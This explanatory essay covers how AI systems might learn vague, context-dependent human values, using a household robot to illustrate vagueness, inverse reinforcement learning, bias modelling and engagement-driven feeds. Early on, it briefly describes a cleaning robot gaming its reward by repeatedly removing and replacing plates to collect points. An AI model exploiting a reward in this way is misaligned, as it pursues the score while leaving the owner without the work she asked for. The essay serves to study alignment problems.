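# How AI systems can learn vague and context-dependent human values

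## What does it mean to say that human values are fuzzy?

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how machines can learn to act on what people care about when nobody has written it down exactly. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to build systems that do what the people affected by them want. Engineers can give a machine a precise goal, such as winning at chess or finding the shortest route to an address, and training methods work well for such goals. Kindness, fairness and a pleasant home are harder to define precisely because their boundaries are unclear, their meaning changes with the situation, and even two people who live together may disagree about them.

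Most of the difficulty appears even in a small case like a household robot. Its owner says "tidy the kitchen" and leaves for work. The counter holds a half-full mug of coffee, a bowl of dough rising under a cloth, a pile of post, a frying pan that is still warm, and some crumbs. A considerate house guest would manage with that instruction, but the engineer programming the robot needs something more explicit.

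### Why a hand-written rule fails

Suppose the engineer settles on one point per object put away. This is a *reward function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The robot's *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to earn as many points as possible.

A policy that scores well here puts the dough in the fridge, where it stops rising. It shuts the warm pan in a drawer full of tea towels and files the post, which the owner had left out to remind herself of a bill. It ignores the crumbs, because crumbs aren't objects that anyone puts away. It also earns a point for every plate the robot takes out and puts back. Systems that exploit a gap like that are a serious problem, but the robot puts the dough in the fridge even when it isn't exploiting a gap.

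The engineer can patch the rule so that each object counts only once and the robot leaves alone anything under a cloth. But if the cloth is lying over dirty cutlery the next evening, the robot will leave the cutlery there. Each patch fits the kitchen the engineer had in mind when she wrote it, but the rule still differs from the request in other situations. Researchers call the reward function that someone wrote, or that a system learned, a *proxy reward* to distinguish it from what people wanted.

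The online essay *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* offers a low-confidence guess at why the patching never seems to finish. People first used a word like "cooperation" for a practice in one particular situation, then stretched it to other situations that seemed similar, and the resulting concept is too irregular for a short formula. A definition that is right in one setting may therefore fail in the next. The essay places prime numbers at the crisp end of a scale and human values near the fuzzy end. One reader replied that mathematicians once had the same trouble with "function" and "polyhedron", and solved it by finding sharper concepts that served the same purposes better. That is a fair description of mathematics, but it helps the engineer less, because the owner who asked for a tidy kitchen will judge the result by her own standard of tidiness rather than by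 a sharper substitute.

If nobody can write the rule, the robot has to learn it from evidence about the owner, most obviously her preferences. A *preference* ranks one option above another. For example, she would rather find the mug where she left it than find it empty and clean. A *value* is something she cares about that explains her preferences, such as not wasting food or making guests feel at home. The same value can support opposite preferences. Hospitality is a reason to clear the counter before a dinner party and to cover it with snacks once people arrive.

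Learning from evidence usually means updating probabilities. Say the robot starts out giving a 50% chance that the owner wants half-full mugs left alone. This starting estimate is its *prior*. Then it sees her come back to a mug and finish it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an owner who wants mugs left alone does this on 80% of occasions, and an owner who doesn't care does it on 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies each possibility by how well it predicted the observation, and rescales:

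- wants mugs left alone: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- doesn't care: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The new estimate, or *posterior*, is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), which is 80%. A second sighting raises it to about 94%. Updating is a powerful method, but it only moves probability among answers already on the list, and it rests on the assumption that exactly one of them is correct.

### Five things that "fuzzy" covers

That condition holds for only some of the robot's problems. "Fuzzy" means that a person's or a group's values fail to give one exact answer, which can happen in at least five different ways.

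The mildest kind is *uncertainty*. The owner firmly believes that her grandmother's cast-iron pan should not go in the dishwasher. The robot doesn't know this, but it could find out by asking one question. Strictly speaking, her values are not fuzzy here. Uncertainty belongs on the list because a robot that lacks the answer when it has to act is in the same position as a robot for which there is no answer.

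*Vagueness* is the existence of borderline cases that no further information would settle. Ten crumbs on the counter may be such a case for "tidy". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes borderline cases as ones that give rise to competing verdicts and ambivalent judgments, such as a receptacle that might be a vase or a bowl. If vases belong in the sitting room and bowls in the cupboard, the robot still has to put it somewhere. In the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classic 1902 definition, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a statement is vague when there are possible situations about which it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker, had she thought of them, would have counted them in or out. The uncertainty arises because the speaker's own habits of language don't settle the case, not because the listener is ignorant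 of something.

Values are *context-dependent* when people value the same act differently in different circumstances. Leaving a sharp knife on the chopping board is fine while someone is cooking but not when a toddler is visiting. Each situation has a clear answer, and the robot goes wrong only if it carries the answer from one to the other. Vagueness seems to be more than context-dependence with the details missing, because borderline cases remain even after the context is specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of "tall", which means different heights for different groups of people. Even "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline cases. Similarly, "tidy enough for a weeknight" and "tidy enough for guests" are different standards, and both have borderline cases.

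One person's values can also be *inconsistent*. On Monday the owner says she wants bare counters, but on Wednesday she complains that the spice jars have been put in the cupboard. She was sincere both times, and nothing in the kitchen had changed. In practice, this is hard to tell apart from context-dependence. Perhaps she was about to cook on Wednesday, and a log that didn't record this would make her look inconsistent when she was being sensible.

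*Disagreement between people* can arise even when each person knows what they want. The owner wants the pans in a drawer and her partner wants them on the hob. Both views are stable, and the robot can learn each with certainty. The household still has no single answer, and asking them more carefully will only confirm the disagreement.

Of these distinctions, the one between uncertainty and vagueness matters most for how a learning system should behave. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a simple test: more knowledge resolves uncertainty but not fuzziness. (He uses "fuzziness" more narrowly than the umbrella sense, to mean what remains once the facts are known.) One of his thought experiments can be adapted to the kitchen. Suppose engineers could simulate the owner perfectly and ask a hundred copies of her about the ten crumbs, varying the wording and the time of day a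 little. Fifty-five copies call the counter tidy and forty-five do not. The engineers now have nothing left to learn about her opinion. They could round it off to "tidy", keep a 55–45 blend, or give both views equal weight. A person has to choose among these options because the data don't determine which one to use.

Philosophers make nearly the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which one method of inquiry can't settle but a better one would, from absolute borderline cases, which no method could settle. Milk that smells slightly odd is a relative case because a laboratory could test it, while the crumbs seem to be an absolute case.

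A system can't tell from a probability alone whether a word is vague or has a fixed cutoff that the system doesn't know. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows how to draw a smooth curve for "tall" by assuming that the cutoff varies, with an average of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and then computing the chance that a given man exceeds it. The chance is 50% for a man of 180 cm and about 84% for a man of 185 cm. The same curve would describe an observer who believes in one fixed cutoff but knows only roughly where it is. So when a robot's model puts "tidy" at 50%, the robot might be unsure of a fixed cutoff and should ask, or "tidy" might have no fixed cutoff, in which case asking is pointless.

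Confusing uncertainty with indeterminacy causes problems in both directions. A robot that treats the crumbs as uncertain will keep collecting evidence, and its posterior will usually concentrate on whichever cutoff fits the data best, say nine crumbs, even though the owner has no exact cutoff. But a builder can also give up too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a snake's tail, which seems to have no definite starting point but in fact begins where the rib cage ends. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded that nobody should ever declare a question closed on grounds of vagueness. Few would go that far, but he was right that people often mistake ignorance for indeterminacy. Armstrong's test is clear in principle but hard to apply, because it depends on what would remain unsettled after all possible inquiry, which no robot will ever complete.

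The line between clear and borderline cases may itself be unclear, though some philosophers deny this. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, for example, and it is just as unclear when twilight begins as when night does. A robot told to act on the clear cases and check with someone on the unclear ones would still need a sharp line between the two, and it has no better source for that line than for the original one.

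### The heap, and three accounts of vagueness

Philosophers have long disputed whether vagueness is really different from ignorance. The dispute centers on a puzzle traditionally credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised August 2025) explains it with grains of wheat. One grain does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, and if two don't, then three don't. Each step seems acceptable because a single grain never seems to make the difference, but enough steps lead to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also runs backwards, from the claim that a million grains make a heap to the claim that a single grain does.

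The puzzle of how many grains make a heap becomes an engineering problem when a robot has to keep a counter tidy. Its reward function must assign a number to a counter with nine crumbs and to one with ten. If it gives a point for a tidy counter, there is an exact number of crumbs at which the point is lost. If it instead subtracts a little for each crumb, there is no sudden cutoff, but the engineer has to decide exactly how much each crumb matters relative to everything else the robot could be doing. In both cases, the reward function depends on a precise choice that the owner didn't make.

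*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) uses the paradox of the heap to introduce a criticism of how whole research communities approach AI safety. It matches each of three standard philosophical accounts of vagueness with a type of feedback that AI developers or their critics favour.

Epistemicism is the philosophical view that a vague word like "heap" has a sharp boundary nobody knows, so some exact number of grains turns a non-heap into a heap. Dobbe and colleagues link it to the view that one ethical option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another, even when we lack the information to say which. The matching form of feedback is preference learning, in which a system observes what people choose and infers the reward function behind those choices. Dobbe and colleagues' main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes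 that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In the kitchen example, this is the robot that watches the household for a month.

Ontic incomparabilism is the view that vague terms have no exact boundary in the world. Even someone who knew every fact about the universe would have no grounds for starting the heap at one grain rather than the next. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with value pluralism, the claim that human values are many and that no single scheme can rank them all. The corresponding feedback is refusal, in which people reject a system's specification as unsuitable. Their examples include scholars who compare facial recognition with plutonium. A family that keeps one shelf exactly as a dead grandfather left it might refuse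 in this sense, by telling the robot that the shelf is outside its job rather than how to weigh the shelf against tidiness.

Under semantic indeterminism, a community's usage sets the boundary of a vague word, so "heap" means whatever the members of a group agree to call a heap. Romans and Persians could draw the line in different places and still agree on the facts about the sand. Dobbe and colleagues find this attitude in research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many competing definitions of bias. They pair it with feedback about equitable outcomes, in which developers measure how a system's results affect different groups and correct the imbalance. The robot's developers could check, for example, whether "tidying" always removes one partner's belongings and never the other's.

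They find a weakness in all three. Preference learning is limited where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it would amount to surveillance. It is unclear whether refusal alone leads to anything more just. A standard that rests on agreed usage tends to leave the hard decisions to whoever applies it. They propose that developers keep several channels open, including one for dissent, and treat the choice of specification as a matter for the affected people to deliberate about. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity, on which two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

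The most important criticism for value learning comes from Dobbe and colleagues, who write that value alignment as a technical project assumes that an exact description of people's preferences already exists or that a machine could discover it. Modeling whatever is missing as uncertainty makes sense only under that assumption. If people partly create their standards by arguing, objecting and deciding, then there is nothing yet for the machine to be uncertain about. Treating all vagueness as uncertainty therefore adopts the first account, in which the boundary is sharp but unknown, without defending it.

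Philosophy supports this argument more strongly than Dobbe and colleagues claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the paradox, most theorists locate vagueness in the meanings of words, and even those who defend sharp boundaries grant that their view is intuitively implausible. Nor do these defenders think that we can find the boundaries. Timothy Williamson, the best known of them, holds that the line depends on everybody's dispositions to use the word, in a way too complex for anyone to work out. Preference learning needs a cutoff that data can reveal, but the leading version of the theory offers only a hidden one.

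The pairing of research communities with theories of vagueness is Dobbe and colleagues' own interpretation, which they illustrate with quotations and examples. An engineer can spread probability over several definitions of "tidy" just to keep track of them, without believing that one is the true definition. This seems reasonable, and the objection to it applies only once evidence accumulates and the probability concentrates on a single definition, because the calculation then works as though a true one existed.

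Vague words can still give clear guidance. Supervaluationism, a family of theories about vagueness, counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. An empty, clean counter is tidy under every acceptable definition of "tidy", while a counter covered in a week's dirty dishes is tidy under none. A cleaning robot can have firm instructions for clear cases like these, which may well make up most of its ordinary work.

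### What alignment research means by "values"

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines whether researchers who aim to align machines with human values say what they take values to be. The team started from four highly cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

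Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences stand in for values in 82%, and 90% treat values as measurable. Only 9% base values on principles. Some 91% name no particular group of people whose values the system should follow, so disagreement between people hardly comes up as a problem.

These figures need some caution. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so a sample of papers that cite them was likely to focus on preferences. The readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the reported 53% for "fixed" is weak evidence. Smart and colleagues say they are not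 claiming an objective survey. The broad finding probably still holds, at least for this strand of the literature up to 2024, because it would take a great many misreadings to turn 79% into a minority.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), call this habit the "preferentist" approach and argue that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values. The IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, reports that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticizes utility functions and plain text as well as preference rankings, arguing that all three make it hard to separate values from other signals.

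Smart and colleagues quote one paper as stating that human values need not be solved before making a very capable model safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Leaving "values" undefined is reasonable if the aim is to prevent disaster, since a robot that never burns the house down is worth having even if no one has settled what tidiness is. But the owner asked for more than that, and a team that wants to meet her request has to take a position on what values are. If the robot's designers treat every choice she makes as a reading of one fixed ranking, they have already assumed that her Monday and Wednesday remarks about the spice jars are noise around a true answer, which may be right for the jars but wrong for the crumbs.

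A method that works well for the cast-iron pan, where an answer exists and the robot just doesn't know it, may not help at all when two people want the pans in different places. So we need to ask which kind of fuzziness a method handles and what must be true for it to work, not only whether it can learn human values.

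## Can an AI system infer values from what people do?

Suppose the household robot spends its first month logging where the owner puts each object, and then has to work out from the log what she cares about. This spares her from having to put her standard of tidiness into words. The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that would have produced the observed behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it.

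Economists have a similar idea, *revealed preference*, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that work on preferences typically deals with single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning handles sequences. The difference matters in a kitchen, for example, where an owner who gets out a bowl, flour and yeast probably wants to bake rather than to have a crowded counter.

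### Starting from perfect choices

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a person who always acts optimally. Their world consists of states (the newspaper is on the table, or it is in the rack), actions, and a table for each action that gives the chance of ending up in each state. Acting optimally means that in every state the person's own action leads to at least as much future reward as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition, which in simplified notation is:

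P\* V ≥ P_a V, for every alternative action a, in every state

P\* describes where the person's own actions lead, P_a describes where action a would lead, and V lists the total future reward available from each state. V depends on the reward function R through V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹ R, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Every comparison is therefore a linear inequality in R, and computers can solve large sets of these efficiently.

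If the owner leaves the newspaper on the table every day, the inequalities require only that "paper on the table" earn at least as much reward as "paper in the rack". Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 1 and 0.99. Even 0 and 0 work, because any behaviour is optimal for an owner who is indifferent. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and treat it as the key issue. They suggest picking the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. Course notes from Brown University (2024) add a cap on the rewards, without which the gap could grow forever, and a penalty that pushes most rewards towards zero.

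If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the table gets 1 and the rack gets −1. This gives the robot an answer, but the engineer's limits determined the size of the gap between the two rewards. The owner might care a great deal about the newspaper or hardly at all.

If she puts the paper in the rack by mistake even once, all her choices are optimal only under rewards that value the table and the rack equally, so the robot has to conclude that she is indifferent.

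### Allowing for mistakes

The common repair is to assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual formula is

P(choice) = exp(β × value of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the option she values most. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking that option.

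In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used a different method to derive a formula of this kind while modelling taxi drivers. They described each journey by features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and defined its reward as a weighted sum of those features. Many probability distributions over journeys would match the average features of the drivers' real trips. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond that match. Under this distribution, the probability of a journey is proportional to exp(reward). There is no separate β because scaling the weights has the same effect.

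To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the features of the real trips with those the current model predicts. If the drivers make fewer hard left turns than predicted, the algorithm raises the penalty for a hard left. It stops adjusting the weights when the two sets of features match.

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained a model on a fifth of the usable trips, then had it predict the routes of 7,403 others from only the start and destination. On average, the predicted route matched the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. It got at least 90% of the route right on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model.

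This gain in prediction is useful, but we learn less from it about the drivers' values. The evaluation compares predicted routes with actual ones, and a model can predict a route correctly while being wrong about why the driver took it. The weights also describe the drivers collectively. If half of them hated interstates and the other half loved them, the model would give them all a preference somewhere in between, which none of them held.

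The result also depends on how the model represents noise in people's choices. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which begin on the same road. If the randomness applies to whole routes, each route has a one-in-three chance. If it applies at each junction, the separate route has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. If a driver actually uses all three equally, a model with noise at the junctions will infer a preference of ln 2 (about 0.69) for the shared road when β is 1, although the driver has no such preference.

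### Three days in four

Now let the owner be less regular and leave the newspaper out on three days in four. With two options, the formula makes the odds of leaving it out equal to exp(β × gap), where the gap is how much more she values having it out. The odds are 3 to 1, so

β × gap = ln 3 = 1.10

The gap is 1.10 if β is 1 and 0.22 if β is 5. The log determines only the product of β and the gap, so the engineer has to get β from another source.

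This hardly matters for the newspaper alone, because "out" beats "in the rack" either way, but it does matter when the robot has to trade one thing off against another. Suppose the owner also locks the back door three nights in four and forgets on the others because she is half asleep. A robot that applies β = 1 to everything will conclude that she cares about the lock exactly as much as the newspaper. If her β at bedtime is really 0.2, the gap for the lock is about 5.5, five times the robot's estimate.

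The formula also treats the fourth day as a slip. But perhaps she leaves the paper out whenever her partner hasn't read it yet, which is three days in four, and puts it away when he has. Her preference is then firm, and she never makes a mistake, but the log doesn't record whether he has read the paper. A robot that has learned the average will leave the paper out every day and be wrong one day in four.

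Or perhaps she always prefers the paper in the rack, but drops it on the table when she comes in tired and is annoyed to see it there the next morning. The true gap then has the opposite sign, and the robot is learning to imitate a habit she would like to break.

Another year of the same log won't distinguish between these accounts, since they all predict three days in four. A more detailed log would show the partner's role. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models taxi drivers' preferences as varying with context, which is possible when the data record the context. The habit is harder to detect, because the difference between a habit and a taste lies in what she thinks of her own behaviour. A camera might record her sighing at the table in the morning, but to learn anything from the sigh, the robot must already assume something about what sighs mean, and that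 assumption has to come from outside the log.

### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is completely general. They split a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into actions and includes her skill, her forgetfulness and all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both parts from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing.

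Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line. Choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy in question. Three extreme pairs show how little the behaviour rules out:

- In the indifferent pair, the planner outputs the owner's behaviour regardless, and the reward function is zero everywhere. She wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
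- In the greedy pair, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else. She is perfectly rational, and on the nights when she left the back door unlocked she wanted it unlocked.
- In the anti-greedy pair, both parts are reversed. The planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and whatever she does earns −1. She hates everything she does and reliably picks the worst option.

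All of these pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, including everything she will do next year.

A robot that picks the wrong pair could do a lot of damage. *Regret* is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy the robot follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The robot cannot rule out that reward function by observing its owner.

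Suppose the best policy scores 50 under a reward function and the worst scores −50. The function's exact negative fits the evidence too. If the robot's policy scores 20 under the original function, it falls 30 points short of the best policy. Under the negative, it scores −20 and falls 70 points short. The two shortfalls always add up to 100, so one of them must be at least 50, which is half the gap between the best and worst scores.

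This is a worst case, and nobody seriously believes that the owner hates everything she does. But Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argues that a learner can't rule out such explanations just by preferring simpler ones. This is surprising because similar "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning usually stop being a problem once the learner favours simplicity.

They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any pair that fits the owner, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that has her policy needs only a few more lines to build any of the three extreme pairs, so these are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. A realistic pair needs more information because it has to specify how strong each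 bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference.

The extreme pairs are short in any reasonable programming language, although someone could rig a language in which the owner's true values have a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic pairs are long, and they support this with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. They also show that, even if the conjecture is false, reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an AI system can't use simplicity to distinguish what the owner wants from its exact opposite.

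The robot's first lesson about half-full mugs had the same gap. Its estimate rose from 50% to 80% only because of two assumed figures for how often each kind of owner finishes a mug. Those figures are assumptions about the planner, since they describe how wants turn into actions. If the two figures were swapped, the same sighting would lower the estimate to 20%.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about what counts as a mistake or a real preference, and they can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The paper compares this with David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

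Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might narrow down what they value. In one of their examples, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that his cards are better. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read her reasoning as a program might be able to tell which goal she had. But they would need to know what the symbols in the program stand for, and working that out for a human brain is a separate problem.

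### Building the mistakes into the model

Armstrong and Mindermann think that, despite the theorem, a few well-chosen assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already tried this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. They were worried about cases like someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Models of noisy rationality treat errors as random, so they mistake an error repeated every day for a preference.

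They modeled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. A month ahead, the person prefers the $110, because $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44. A person like this plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the day comes.

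In one experiment, simulated people walk around a small grid looking for lunch. A *naive* person takes the shortest path to the vegetarian café, not foreseeing that she will change her mind and go into a donut shop on the way. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An algorithm considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, types of planning and levels of randomness in their choices, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which combinations best explain the observed walks.

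In one test, the simulated person ends up at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because her long detour on the second occasion makes little sense unless she was avoiding the donuts. The team showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% also inferred that she prefers the café.

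The result shows that an explicit model of bias can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same choices, but not that the reversed conclusion is right. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. People agreed more clearly in another experiment, where 120 participants knew that the walker liked the café and gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. In both experiments, though, the standard of correctness was what other people would infer. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority for further work.

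Their model also assumes that the walker's true preference is the one she would have if delay didn't matter, and it treats the pull of the nearby donut as interference. Many smokers would agree with that view of their smoking. But if an owner keeps meaning to clear the counter and sits down with a friend instead, the model would infer that she really wants a clear counter, when she might think that sitting down was the better choice.

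Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge one another's rationality and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An engineer could try to write these assumptions down, but Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that they vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of survey questions can also shift how people assess their own values. The assumptions an AI system would need to work out what its owner wants are therefore partly vague themselves.

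Another option is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 conference submission, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, in which a flexible planner starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to fit someone whose errors are systematic. They call it a promising first try, but the method has to assume that people are close to noisily rational. That is much weaker than assuming they are exactly so, but it is still a normative assumption.

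### What people click and what they say they want

Social media platforms already infer what people want from their behaviour on a large scale. They rank posts by predicting what each user will click, share or linger over, and treat this engagement as a sign of what the user wants to see. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and may refill it, while the guest silently hopes that the bowl will disappear.

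The model splits the user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a forward-looking part, system 2. After each post, system 1 moves on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. After some point, further posts take time but bring system 2 no benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the user gets value from five posts on average, each worth 2 points, and that looking at any post uses 1 point's worth of her time. Without system 1, she leaves after five posts, 5 points better off. With it, system 1 keeps her looking at an average of p/(1 − p) extra posts after she has had enough. If p is 0.5, she sees six posts and ends up 4 points ahead. If the platform finds content that raises p to 0.8, she sees nine posts and gains only 1 point, so engagement rises by half while her benefit falls by three quarters. Once p passes about 0.83, a visit does her more harm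 than good, and a user who foresees this stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which engagement climbs steadily until people abruptly quit.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating their behaviour as their preference. The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. They also warn against assuming that everything people consume eagerly is bad for them. If guests eagerly eat salad, for example, the host can safely refill the bowl.

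Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for this kind of mismatch on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two lists separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow. The participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

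The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with this kind of ranking, which suggests that they like it. Yet Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

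The participants were crowd workers who used Twitter in the Chrome browser, and platforms have changed their algorithms since 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for other users or current platforms. A disagreement between behaviour and survey answers also doesn't show which is right, because people may endorse a feed that flatters them. When Milli and colleagues built a timeline from the tweets that people said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly also more posts that agreed with the user's existing views.

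In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the basic human values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users and compared them with the users' stated values. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for those values. They trace the mismatch to tensions in the engagement itself, so if they are right, predicting clicks more accurately won't close the gap.

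### Adding a sentence to the demonstration

The ambiguity takes a more everyday form in robotics. The owner might guide the robot's arm to show it how to carry the bowl of dough across the kitchen, along a path that curves away from an open window. She may want to keep the dough away from the draught, close to the oven, or away from the post on the counter. One demonstration fits all of these explanations, and a system that has seen only a few demonstrations can mistake an accidental detail for her preference.

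*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to narrow the choice. The person gives a short instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop", along with the demonstration. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then marks each part of the scene as relevant or irrelevant. These marks form the *mask*. Training adds random noise to the irrelevant parts and penalizes the system if its estimate of the reward changes, so the system learns to ignore those parts.

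If the instruction is vague, such as "stay away", the language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model completes the instruction as "stay away from the table".

The main test used a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Each preference specified whether to seek, avoid or ignore each of five features, such as distance from the laptop. Earlier methods that simply feed the instruction into the reward model needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. A cruder version that deleted the parts labelled irrelevant did badly when the language model made mistakes, because it threw away information that mattered, whereas the softer penalty made it possible to recover from those mistakes.

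When the instructions were vague, the language model recovered the intended meaning about 76% of the time. Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on a physical robot arm with 1,200 demonstrations. The trajectories it chose fell short of the best available, as measured by the true preference, by 45% less than the earlier method's did. This reduction was 59% when the researchers supplied perfect masks, so errors in the masks still made the method's choices worse.

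Masked IRL makes good progress on deciding which features a demonstration is about, but not on the rest of the problem. Its reward model still assumes noisy rationality, with the same exponential formula as in 2008. The preferences in its experiments were exact by design, and the two people who guided the physical arm were experts acting out preferences that the experimenters had assigned. Nobody demonstrated a habit they disliked or was unsure what they wanted. The language model's predictions about what a speaker cares about also act as a normative assumption. Engineers don't have to write this assumption down, which is convenient but makes it harder to inspect.

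### What the method needs

Inferring values from behavior works best when a person has a definite preference and usually acts on it. If the owner always washes her grandmother's cast-iron pan by hand, a robot that sees this a few times can safely copy her, even if it never learns why. When her choices depend on circumstances, the robot's record of her behavior has to include those circumstances, such as whether her partner has read the newspaper before she throws it out. The record also has to cover varied situations, because a robot that has only observed weeknights has little evidence about what she wants at a dinner party.

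The data isn't enough; somebody also has to supply a model of the mistakes people make. The model should cover how reliable the owner is at different times of day and which of her regular actions she would disown. An engineer can build it by guessing, borrowing from psychology or asking her, but collecting more data on her behaviour can't replace it. A wrong model does the most harm where people's habits differ from their considered opinions, as with smoking or late-night scrolling.

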